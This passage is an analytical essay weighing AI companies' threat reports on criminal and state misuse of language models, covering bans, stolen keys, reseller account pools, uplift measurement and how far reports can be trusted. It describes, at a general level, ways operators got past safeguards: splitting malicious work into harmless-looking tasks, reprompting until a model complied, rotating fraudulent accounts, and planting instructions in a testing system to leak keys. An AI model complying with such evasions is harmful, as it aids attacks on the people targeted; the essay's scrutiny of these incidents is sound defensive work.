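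The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. They took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, by Anthropic's estimate, including records of party donors and applications from students, some of them minors. Cancelling the keys would not have removed the dark web search engine where the hacktivist combined stolen material with earlier leaks, and where visitors could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name.

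A developer can cancel a stolen key, but this also cuts off the customer who owns it, and the thief can switch to another key. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign, but it doesn't say how, or whether the hacktivist later found more keys.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortion group, stole keys to several AI companies' models while attacking an AI vendor. It inserted instructions into the vendor's automated software-testing system that made the system reveal its passwords and keys. The group then switched to the stolen model keys and continued attacking the vendor at the vendor's expense. If one AI company had cancelled its key, the group could still have used the others.

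The operator tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. Ordinary customers' keys gave it access to models already on sale, but restricting who could use the new model seems to have kept it out.

### A platform that runs without Claude

The Malian surveillance platform now runs without Claude, on local computers with local AI models, including when it writes a file on the owner of a phone number. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the platform's design and programming but not its use.

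The ban may still cause problems, because the consultant who built the platform can no longer ask Claude to fix faults or update the software when phone networks change. But the consultant could hire programmers or use another model to maintain the existing code.

The timing of a ban probably matters most in cases like this. If Anthropic had banned the accounts in the first week, the intelligence service might have had only a few unfinished components. By the time of the ban, the service had a platform it could run without Claude.

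### Who is behind a reseller's account?

Many operators get accounts and keys from an underground market. Thieves collect keys that companies published by mistake, or infect people's computers to steal their login details. Others create accounts with false names and stolen payment cards. Brokers sell this access to resellers, who offer customers a single service and forward their requests through whichever account still works.

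The developer can then no longer assume that one account means one user, because an account may carry many people's requests and one person's requests may be spread over many accounts. The account in biological case 3 served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Reviewing a whole account is much less useful when it contains so many people's projects.

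Sometimes the user doesn't know which model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were asking Kimi to analyse surveillance data about a particular person. If Anthropic had closed those accounts, the customer might have got an answer from Kimi instead.

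State-linked hackers use similar methods. In May 2026, Google described a China-linked group, UNC6201, that tried to use a publicly available script to register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. Another, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google says such methods protect operators from bans and save them money through free trials.

The table shows who would lose access if a developer acted against each kind of account.

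| Type of access | Whose details the developer has | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own account | The operator's, possibly under a false name | The operator, until they get another account |
| Pool of fraudulent accounts | Invented or stolen identities | Nobody for long, if enough accounts remain |
| Stolen key | A legitimate customer's | The customer, and the thief until they find another key |
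| Reseller | The reseller's false accounts or stolen keys | The reseller's customers, until it replaces the accounts |
| Partner with zero data retention | The partner's | All the partner's users, including honest ones |

Google recommends looking for patterns in the network traffic of services that pool accounts. This would let developers act against a reseller without first identifying its customers. Doing so could cut off many operators at once, but the developer might never identify them and would then have trouble recognising them elsewhere.

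The market is also risky for buyers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers.

### Why do customers want zero data retention?

Businesses put a lot of confidential information into AI models. The requests that Chinese AI companies forwarded to Claude included internal code, working passwords and the full specifications of a technology company's flagship AI programme. If a developer doesn't keep such conversations, hackers can't steal them later and courts can't order the developer to hand them over. Law firms and hospitals also have to protect their clients' and patients' secrets.

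But the arrangement also makes it harder to recognise a banned operator who comes back, because investigators have only account details, network data and whatever the automated filters flagged. After the bans, the scientists' platform still reached Claude through partners. Anthropic could have cut them off, but those partners' other customers would have lost access too.

A developer could keep only the exchanges that its classifiers flag. This would protect most customers' secrets while giving investigators some evidence, but it would miss projects made up of harmless-looking requests. The developer could also require partners to check who their customers are, a more limited version of the trusted-user programmes that Anthropic proposes for biology. That would work only if partners did the checks properly, and a partner that earns money from every customer has some reason to be lax.

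### What have bans and other measures achieved?

Some bans seem to have come early enough to prevent harm. The S2T-linked platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf was still in its pilot stage when Anthropic banned the account behind it. The operator had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, but Anthropic doesn't believe the operator had used them. Anthropic also found no evidence that the operator had infiltrated private groups or broken into people's devices, capabilities that S2T had reportedly advertised. This case is better evidence that bans work than one in which the operator had already published thousands of articles. However, the company could have continued the project with another model.

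Safeguards can also make misuse harder or less productive, even if they don't end it. Researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but its safeguards worsened their results until they gave up. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Much of the campaign moved to the other company's model, and Zhipu used the older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

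A company can help stop an operator from moving to a competitor by sharing what it knows, as OpenAI did with its tip about Kenya. Sharing can also help when there is no account to ban. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI, though probably not Gemini, to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented a planned mass attack.

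Acting against the people who supply accounts could affect many operators at once. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of the company's actions against cybercrime, describes a case from September 2023. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals. Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure and improved its own detection, and says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. The accounts were not specifically for AI models, and Microsoft doesn't say how long the reduction lasted. But Microsoft did measure what happened after it intervened, and the AI threat reports mostly lack such measurements.

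### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft also went to court over AI misuse by a group it calls Storm-2139. The group used customers' stolen login details to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Some members made tools to get around the safeguards, and others sold access to people who wanted to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

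In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unidentified people, according to its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to their business, and the case helped the company learn more about the people involved. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four alleged developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign law enforcement.

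The lawsuit alarmed some members. They speculated online about who the defendants were, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft sees this as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but people alarmed by a lawsuit can still continue under new names. One email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. If so, a lawsuit against ten people left nearly all the customers free to look for another seller.

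The final outcome is unclear. In its timeline, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft says it cut off the group's income by seizing the domains through which the group sold access, but mentions no judgment, arrest or conviction. It does report arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another, so it includes such results in at least some cases. Criminal investigations can take years and may not be public, but the documented result so far is the loss of the websites. Microsoft describes this kind of work as "often continuous, not one-and-done", because criminals adapt.

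### How many operators come back?

None of the four companies appears to publish the share of banned operators who regain access. Anthropic gives individual examples. It expects the operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news network to try again and has built automated detection for that operator's habits. OpenAI also looks for returning operators, as its Kenyan tip shows. Google's May 2026 tracker describes tools that help operators keep access despite bans, but no case of a banned operator coming back.

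A published return rate would help, but it would include only the operators whom the company recognised. If a company banned 100 operators and later recognised ten of them, at least ten had returned. The other 90 might have given up, moved to a competitor, or come back unrecognised with new identities and habits. The company would also need to report how long each operator had been away, because a ban that keeps someone out for a year is much more useful than one that keeps them out for a weekend.

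## Did the models make the operators more capable?

How much a ban hurts an operator depends on how much the model was helping. Anthropic calls this help "uplift" and defines it as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. The threat reports use the idea for at least four different things.

Suppose a criminal normally spends two days preparing a phishing campaign. With a model, he might finish in an hour, which is a gain in speed. He might target 50 companies instead of five, which is a gain in volume. He might target companies in Japan even though he can't read Japanese, so the model has given him a skill he lacked. Or he might do something no criminal had managed before, which would be novelty.

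| Kind of uplift | Example | What we don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours | How long the same people used to take |
| Volume | A Chinese office that monitors religious groups produced thousands of investigations a month | How many it produced before, and whether anyone used them |
| Missing skill | An operator who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria | How far translation software would have got them |
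| Novelty | No clear case | Whether anyone has achieved it unnoticed |

The Chinese office is one of the few cases in which Anthropic describes an operation before it used AI. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office. That would be a large gain in volume per employee, but the case study doesn't include the number of analysts or their output. Thousands of files a month are also of little use to a security service without the staff to read them.

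### What the companies have claimed

In October 2025, OpenAI said that the operators it had banned were mostly adding AI to the way they already worked. It found no evidence that they were using new tactics or that its models had given hackers novel offensive capabilities. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and repair their tools, which OpenAI said gave them "incremental efficiency". They discussed encryption in detail with the model but were still careless, protecting their own traffic with a single fixed key and leaving implausible contact details in their email signatures.

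OpenAI sets a high bar for uplift, however. In one case, involving a Russian-speaking malware developer, it concluded that the operator had gained nothing that wasn't available from public sources. But a model can apply public knowledge to the operator's own broken program, which a manual can't do, so the developer could have become considerably more skilled even if OpenAI's finding is right. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, though, which suggests that the developer already had much of the skill. OpenAI could not verify what any of these hackers did outside ChatGPT.

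Google's emphasis shifted from productivity gains to malware that uses a model while it runs. Its May 2026 tracker describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app discovered by the security company ESET. The app sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google contrasts it with older malware of this type, which relies heavily on a human operator. An operator could make the same taps remotely, so the main gain is probably that one criminal can control more phones. Google gives no number of victims.

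In the same tracker, Google reported that research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses, and that no influence operation had gained "breakthrough capabilities" from trying to use AI. The shift in Google's claims therefore fits the most advanced examples better than the typical operator.

By September 2026, Anthropic was arguing that AI had made familiar hacking techniques much cheaper. None of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, but they left much of the labour to AI. Because the possible reward stays about the same, Anthropic argues, hackers can now profit from targets that were previously not worth the trouble. For example, if an attack costs $5,000 in labour and brings in $3,000 on average, a sensible criminal won't bother. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the criminal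 has a reason to attack every similar company, which could do a great deal of harm even without new techniques.

Two of Anthropic's cases involved previously unknown software flaws. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 confirmed several in a security product. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. Hackers were looking for unknown flaws long before they had AI, so these cases still fit the claim that the techniques were familiar, even though the flaws were new. That may not matter to the victims, since nobody can install a fix for a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

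Anthropic also makes a stronger claim, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". There is less evidence for this, because Anthropic rarely describes what the operators could do before they used AI. It calls the hacktivist's case an example of AI closing the capability gap, but says nothing about the hacktivist's previous experience. At least some of GTG-10007's members already had relevant training. In the weapons cases, Anthropic says the operators already had expertise in the hardware that Claude wrote software for.

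The recruitment of informants in Syria is a better example of a skill the operator lacked, because we know the operator didn't speak Arabic. Even there, the operator could have hired a translator or used translation software, though the software would not have helped the operator judge whether the deception was convincing.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Individual cases can't show what hackers typically gain, especially if the developer picked them because they were unusual. Guru and colleagues therefore studied the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which were some of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers needed enough detail to identify the techniques involved, so the selection probably favours long and busy accounts over those used only briefly.

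For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the hacking techniques from the summary, and matched these to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observed actions and 482 different techniques. They don't say how many of the actions succeeded, and the counts exclude anything the summaries left out.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
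| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or getting around security software | about 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most operators used Claude to prepare for attacks, and only 54 accounts used it to move through a network. Many operators may never have reached that stage, because a hacker has to break into a network before moving through it. The low number therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude was bad at the task or that hackers preferred to do it themselves.

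The accounts that did use Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that distinguished high-risk operators as well. This is partly to be expected, because the score includes the actual or potential consequences of the activity, and someone inside a victim's network can do more damage than someone still writing malware.

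According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled operators used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do the difficult work inside a network for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Help Net Security's headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, goes further than the data. Anthropic counted what people used Claude for, not how many of their attacks succeeded, so a beginner who tried 16 techniques may have failed at all of them.

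The skill ratings are also uncertain because Claude based them on each operator's prompts and use of tools. An expert who leaves the details to the model may write short, careless prompts and be rated a beginner, while a beginner whose AI agent runs advanced tools may be rated an expert. Either mistake would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

There is no comparable group from before AI either. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but give no figures for hackers at that time. Without those figures, we can't tell whether beginners have caught up or whether the number of techniques was always a poor measure of skill.

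### Why did the risk scores rise?

The share of accounts with risk scores of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping hackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

An account's score is the sum of three parts. Up to 35 points are for the threat posed by the operator, which covers intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 are for what Guru and colleagues call vulnerability, which covers how capable the model was of helping with the requested harm and how risky the interface was. Up to 30 are for actual or potential impact.

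Security specialists traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact. An account with 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would then score zero, even if its owner had just finished working malware. Anthropic's system adds the scores, so the same account gets 55. This makes sense for deciding which accounts deserve attention, and Guru and colleagues say clearly that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. But it doesn't isolate uplift either, because a skilled hacker with obvious bad intentions gets points for both and would have had both without Claude.

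The higher scores could have several causes, and more than one may be at work.

The operators may have started doing more dangerous things. Their use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and their use of it for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Use for developing tools fell by 12%, and for phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit the researchers' explanation, but they are fairly small. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the researchers say the most common techniques and their frequency didn't change much.

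Anthropic released stronger models during the study, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The score depends partly on how much the model could help, so a hacker who made the same request in both halves of the year could get a higher score the second time. That might reflect a real increase in danger, but it would be due to changes in Claude rather than in the hacker.

If Anthropic became better at finding serious operators it had previously missed, the share of high scores would rise even if the hackers using Claude stayed the same. Better records could have a similar effect, because only accounts with enough detail were included.

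Claude graded the operators' skill, and Anthropic's safety classifiers contributed to the impact score. The researchers don't say whether they used the same versions of Claude and the classifiers for the whole year, and a change to either could shift the results.

Reporting the result as the share of accounts above a threshold also makes it look larger, because that share can change a lot when many accounts score close to the threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points (an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't publish the spread), an average increase of about six points out of 100 would raise the share from 33% to 56%. A six-point increase might still matter, but it would sound much less dramatic.

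Guru and colleagues checked whether the skill ratings were distorting their results by recalculating the scores without them. The ranking of the accounts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96, which is good evidence that the skill ratings don't determine which accounts rank highest. It doesn't explain why scores rose over time, because a stronger model could raise every account's score without changing the ranking. Separate averages for threat, vulnerability and impact in each half of the year would be more informative.

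The small shift towards work inside networks suggests that at least some of the rise is real, but the jump from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of how much more capable the operators became. It also can't support the researchers' claim that the number of hackers using AI is growing, because they chose the accounts from a larger group and don't say how large that group was in each half of the year.

### Did AI find a zero-day for criminals?

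In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it had found that it believed AI had helped develop. Prominent criminals were behind the exploit, which targeted an administration tool and worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password.

Google has high confidence that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit. Its main evidence is the style of the code, which had a tidy textbook layout and many tutorial-style explanatory notes. The code also included an invented severity score, which security specialists use to rate how dangerous a flaw is. A criminal who wants to keep a flaw secret has no obvious reason to rate it.

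This is strong evidence that a model wrote at least some of the code, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model to write the program. Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw depends on the type of flaw, a mistake in the tool's logic rather than an error that makes it crash. Ordinary scanning software tends to miss such mistakes, whereas language models are increasingly good at spotting them. But experienced people also find them by reading code. The criminals' conversations with the model would probably show whether it found the flaw, but Google doesn't have those conversations if the criminals used another company's model.

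In its summary, Google says only that AI helped develop the exploit, which is easier to defend than the claim about discovery. People have found and exploited zero-days for decades, so even if the model did both here, the case would be new mainly because AI was involved. The criminals may have been able to do the work themselves, in which case AI would have saved them time. Google reports no victims, so we can learn little from the case about how much harm such help can cause.

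### The same operator without the model

To measure uplift, we would need to know what the same operator would have done without the model. The criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 potentially affected 17 organisations in about a month, but Anthropic's records can't show how many he would have attacked in that time without it. Claude made little difference to the number of victims if he could have attacked 15 by himself, but a large difference if he could have attacked only one.

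We can sometimes roughly estimate how much labour a model replaced. The dating app studio GTG-15001 had Claude write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a human worker could write 500 a day, the studio would have needed about 340 people. Large scam centres do employ many people to write messages, so the work was possible without AI. But the studio didn't have to find, house and supervise those workers, and might never have started if it had needed so many. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 500 messages a day, and it doesn't measure whether humans would have been more convincing.

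"Without the model" can also mean either with no AI at all or with another company's model. Comparing against no AI measures what AI has added to crime in general, while comparing against another company's model measures what one developer's model added. That could be close to zero if a competitor's model is as good and as likely to comply.

Anthropic comes closest to the second comparison. It judged that a stronger Claude model would have given the bird flu researcher much more help, based partly on the messages and partly on what it knew about its models' abilities. This is more informative than calling the help dangerous, but it is still Anthropic's estimate, since nobody observed the researcher doing the same work with the stronger model or with no model.

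Comparing operators before and after they started using AI would help, but it could mislead. A hacker who starts using Claude in March and attacks twice as many companies in April may also have hired a colleague, bought better tools or gained experience. Comparing hackers who use AI with those who don't could also mislead, because the more ambitious ones may be the first to try it. Researchers could avoid these problems by randomly giving some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then setting both groups the same task in a test network. But the volunteers would not have a criminal's contacts, stolen passwords or months to practise.

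Outside data could show whether attacks are becoming more common or successful overall. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report is only partly independent of the study by Guru and colleagues, who supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data they later used. If the two publications agree about how hackers use AI, this may be because they describe the same banned Claude accounts. Verizon's breach figures from other sources would be a better check. Even these could not isolate the effect of AI, because the number of recorded breaches also depends on how quickly companies fix flaws, how well they protect passwords, and how many report breaches.

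## How far can the reports be trusted?

A threat report usually makes three claims: that something happened, that a particular party did it, and that the model contributed in a particular way. Outsiders can check whether something happened much more easily than how the model contributed, because they can't read the conversations with the model.

| Claim | What outsiders may be able to check | What usually only the developer can check |
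|---|---|---|
| The activity happened | Posts, websites, victims' network records | Work that never left the model |
| A particular party did it | Leaked documents, public details of who runs a page | Sign-up and login records |
| The model contributed as described | Published text that matches the model's output | The conversations, including refusals |

### Three accounts of the hotel attacks

There is unusually good outside evidence for the hotel WiFi attacks that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006. On July 23, 2026, the security firm ReliaQuest reported that attackers had taken over guest WiFi equipment, mostly in hotels, in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and were using it to get into business travellers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described the same campaign eight days later, and Anthropic's report followed in September.

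Microsoft lists 12 indicators, each with the date it was first seen, and any organisation that keeps network records can check those records for them. According to CyberInsider, ReliaQuest found four web domains that imitated Microsoft services. All four are on Microsoft's list, and Microsoft first saw three of them before ReliaQuest published, so it apparently had its own data.

The attribution is less certain. ReliaQuest noticed similarities with APT28, a Russian hacking group, but also enough differences that it did not attribute the campaign. Microsoft attributed it to part of Midnight Blizzard, a different Russian group, because of overlaps in techniques and victims. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. But Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so we shouldn't treat Microsoft's and Anthropic's attributions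 as independent. If one company made a mistake, the other may have repeated it.

The evidence is weakest on what Claude did, because only Anthropic describes the AI agents. Microsoft says the group used AI in a significant portion of its operations, but doesn't say which model. It suspects that AI helped write one password-stealing program, because detailed comments in the code explain the author's decisions. It also saw the group revise another program quickly, which fits Anthropic's account of agents rebuilding malware, but skilled programmers can work quickly too.

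Anthropic's account also adds to Microsoft's on how the attackers got into the WiFi networks. In July, Microsoft was still investigating this and suspected they had access to a service that many venues shared. Anthropic later reported that the attackers had used compromised administrator logins at three or more companies that run hotel WiFi. Those companies could confirm this, but Anthropic doesn't name them.

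### A leaked brochure and GTG-54009

The outside evidence on GTG-54009, the platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, is three years older than Anthropic's report. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) described a 93-page sales brochure that Forbidden Stories found among more than 500,000 leaked documents from Colombia's armed forces. The reporters traced the brochure to the surveillance company S2T by comparing its graphics and technical terms with those on S2T's website. S2T did not respond to their questions.

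In the brochure, S2T offered software that identifies a group's opinions on a political issue and spreads talking points through fake accounts that like and share each other's posts. The operator in Anthropic's case gave Claude roughly 25 social media posts at a time and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The operator also had Claude write posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government.

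Anthropic says its findings "independently corroborate" the 2023 investigation. They make it more credible that someone was building the kind of system described in the brochure, but they are weaker evidence that S2T was building it, because the brochure had been public for three years and Anthropic could have used it to identify a suspect. S2T also has competitors. Representatives of seven companies in the field, including an S2T reseller, met Colombian military officials in early 2022, and some of the others may well sell similar products.

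Anthropic attributes the platform to S2T or someone acting on its behalf, but doesn't state a confidence level. It also thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf. Rueckert identified clients in Singapore and Israel, a probable one in Bangladesh, and possible ones in several other countries, none of them in the Gulf.

The indicators Anthropic published for this case are of little use for checking the attribution. They are the names of fake accounts and the hashtags that the software tracked. Account records might settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

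### When the model's text appears online

Published text can connect a model to an operation more directly. In the Russian operation that invented Dr Manuel Godsin, the user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. One article on a Ghanaian news site lacked the dashes that ChatGPT's version had, which left a sentence garbled. This is hard to explain unless someone edited ChatGPT's text.

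A match doesn't always show which text came first, since people also paste published articles into ChatGPT. Dates help establish the order in another case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. A Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on October 26, 2025, and it appeared online the next day. But outsiders can see only the published article, so they have to take OpenAI's word for the earlier version and its date.

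Evidence from a social media company is more independent, because that company has its own records. OpenAI began investigating the Godsin operation after a lead from Meta, which also banned the operation's Facebook pages. Before the ban, Facebook publicly listed Russia and Ukraine among the locations of some pages' managers. These locations support OpenAI's view that the operation was probably Russian, but they don't show who employed the people behind it.

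For the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI could draw on older findings about Chinese influence operations. The user mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal details, calling it by an unusual name that also appears in the logo of a site OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in May 2024. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the US Department of Justice had accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad with similar methods. These findings make OpenAI's account quite plausible, but they don't prove where the user worked.

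### Figures that nobody else can check

Many of the most interesting figures have no outside support. Anthropic is the only source for the claim that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian operator GTG-30006, and for the disputed estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Other figures, such as the Cambodian scammers' earnings, come from the operators themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI usually say when they are repeating such claims, which may be lies even when the companies report them accurately.

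News coverage adds less confirmation than it seems to. The Next Web repeats Anthropic's statement that a Chinese religious affairs office now produces thousands of investigations a month. It clearly attributes this to Anthropic, and the interviews it quotes are with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, so this article and any others like it count as a single source for the number.

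Anthropic also makes reassuring claims that are hard to check. In two of the cases involving stolen AI keys, it stresses that the thieves took the keys from customers and never compromised Anthropic's own systems. Both claims may well be true, and the customers could confirm at least the first, but Anthropic also has its reputation to protect.

### What do the companies gain from publishing?

Anthropic says it publishes these reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and because its findings can help other developers and governments. It could also have less public-spirited motives. Exposing spies makes a developer look vigilant, and reporting that criminals used AI to do the work of a whole team also shows customers that the product is powerful.

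Some of the doubts about this kind of publicity come from inside the industry. In *Fact vs Hype*, the January 2026 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Microsoft security researcher Crane Hassold complained that many presentations and articles describe what criminals could do with AI, which he said was very different from what they were actually doing. He said people assume that AI wrote a convincing phishing email, though such emails existed decades before ChatGPT. His colleague Chloé Messdaghi agreed that investigators can often make a good guess about whether AI was used but lack solid proof.

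The critics were talking mainly about evidence from outside the model, where their criticism is strongest. OpenAI and Anthropic can tell whether a message came from their own models. Hassold was also too sceptical on at least one point. He dismissed the idea that criminals could use AI to produce one zero-day after another, arguing that models learn from what already exists. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-10007 had found and confirmed several zero-days with Claude's help.

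Developers also have reasons to play down misuse. A report that lists everything a model did for criminals could frighten customers and attract lawsuits. This makes admissions of failure more believable than claims of success. Anthropic gained little prestige from reporting that Claude had helped police select citizens for "control", or that Claude had made up passwords during a hacking campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that most of the influence operations they caught had little impact, although a large audience would have made a more dramatic story.

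But a company that admits one failure may not have disclosed them all. Some admissions also serve the company's interests. The biological cases, for example, support Anthropic's argument for trusted-user programmes.

The political incentives are clearest in the distillation cases. Anthropic accuses seven companies based in China of copying its models, and would benefit if governments made this harder. The Next Web notes that the accusations coincided with a US intelligence advisory naming six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims. Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts and exchanges come from its own logs. The advisory would be useful confirmation only if the agencies had evidence other than Anthropic's.

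China, Russia and Iran also feature prominently in the reports for less political reasons. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in those countries, so even harmless use from there breaks its rules. It has also searched for users at institutions linked to adversarial states, which would turn up more Chinese cases than an equally thorough search of every country. Anthropic does report on operators elsewhere, including a French advertising agency and people working for officials in the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, so it doesn't simply ignore misuse from countries friendly to the US. But its selection of cases is still weak evidence of which countries misuse AI most.

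Commercial interests also show in the advice to readers. Anthropic tells customers to buy AI access only through authorised channels, and much of Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* explains how its security products detect the attacks. The advice may still be good. For example, cheap access to Claude turned out to be a trap for GTG-50021's customers.

Finally, the companies leave out some details to protect victims and future investigations. Naming a victim could expose it to lawsuits or further attacks, and explaining exactly how investigators recognised an operator would help that operator hide next time. These are good reasons for secrecy, but a company could also give them when withholding something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

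### What each company publishes

The table compares Anthropic's report of September 2026, OpenAI's of February and Microsoft's of July with Google's series of AI threat trackers.

| Publisher | Technical indicators | Confidence in attribution | Failures of its own safeguards | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For many cases, sometimes only a sample | High, medium or low for some cases | Admits several | Exact for many cases |
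| OpenAI | Names websites, hashtags and fake personas | Mostly words such as "likely" | Shows some harmful outputs but doesn't call them failures | Exact for two of seven cases |
| Google | Describes malware and tools | High confidence for some findings | Describes one clear case | Says it disabled accounts, often without a count |
| Microsoft | Twelve, with dates and searches that customers can run | Gives reasons but no level | Doesn't say which model the hackers used | None |

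Microsoft's reports are the most useful to defenders, and Anthropic's are the most open about the company's own failures. In most of its cases, OpenAI describes the accounts it banned as "a cluster", "a small set" or "a number of" accounts, so readers can't tell whether it banned a few or hundreds.

An exact count of accounts is less informative than it looks, however, because some operators use many more than others. The fake-news operator in Bangladesh used 29, while the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform used one. The number of requests each operator made and the number the model refused would be more informative, but the companies rarely publish both.

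A developer that publishes no threat reports may have no misuse to report, or it may not have looked. Developers of downloadable models, such as Meta with Llama, can't report much about private copies. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called OpenAI's reports a "brief window" into misuse and predicted that operators would be running their own models within a year. He was partly right, since the Russian network CopyCop and Mali's intelligence service run their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still finding many operators on their services in 2026.

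### Does the law require any of this?

The main legal duties to report misuse cover much less than the companies' voluntary reports. US law requires online services that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That can include images made with AI, but a company has no similar duty to report a phishing campaign or a fake news site.

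The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A developer might have to report an attack that shut down a power company, but would not have to report 50 political tweets that nobody read.

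California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Misuse counts mainly if it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines by risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of the cases in Anthropic's September report clearly reached that level.

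Under the European and Californian laws, developers send these incident reports to public authorities, which don't have to publish them in full. California also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and that ban might cover some claims about biological weapons. But neither law requires anyone to compare a published threat report with the developer's records. A company that counted its refusals wrongly, or left out its worst case, would probably have to find and correct the mistake itself.

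## What can published cases show about how well safeguards work?

Published cases can show that a safeguard worked or failed at least once, but not how often safeguards work, even if an auditor checked every case against the developer's records and found no mistakes. For example, Claude refused to write a report for a police academy student in China but complied after more prompting, while a classifier blocked every exchange about a real grant application for altering a virus. We can't predict from either case how safeguards would handle similar requests.

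One case can disprove an absolute claim, but developers rarely make absolute claims. SC Media quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model, which describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. One successful break would not disprove that description. To test it, we would need to know how many hackers had tried to break the safeguards and how long they had spent trying.

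Published cases are more useful for showing how a safeguard fails than how often it fails. An engineer who reads that an Iranian operator split the work of building phishing pages into small web-development tasks can look for the same tactic without knowing how common it is.

### Why doesn't a count of cases give a success rate?

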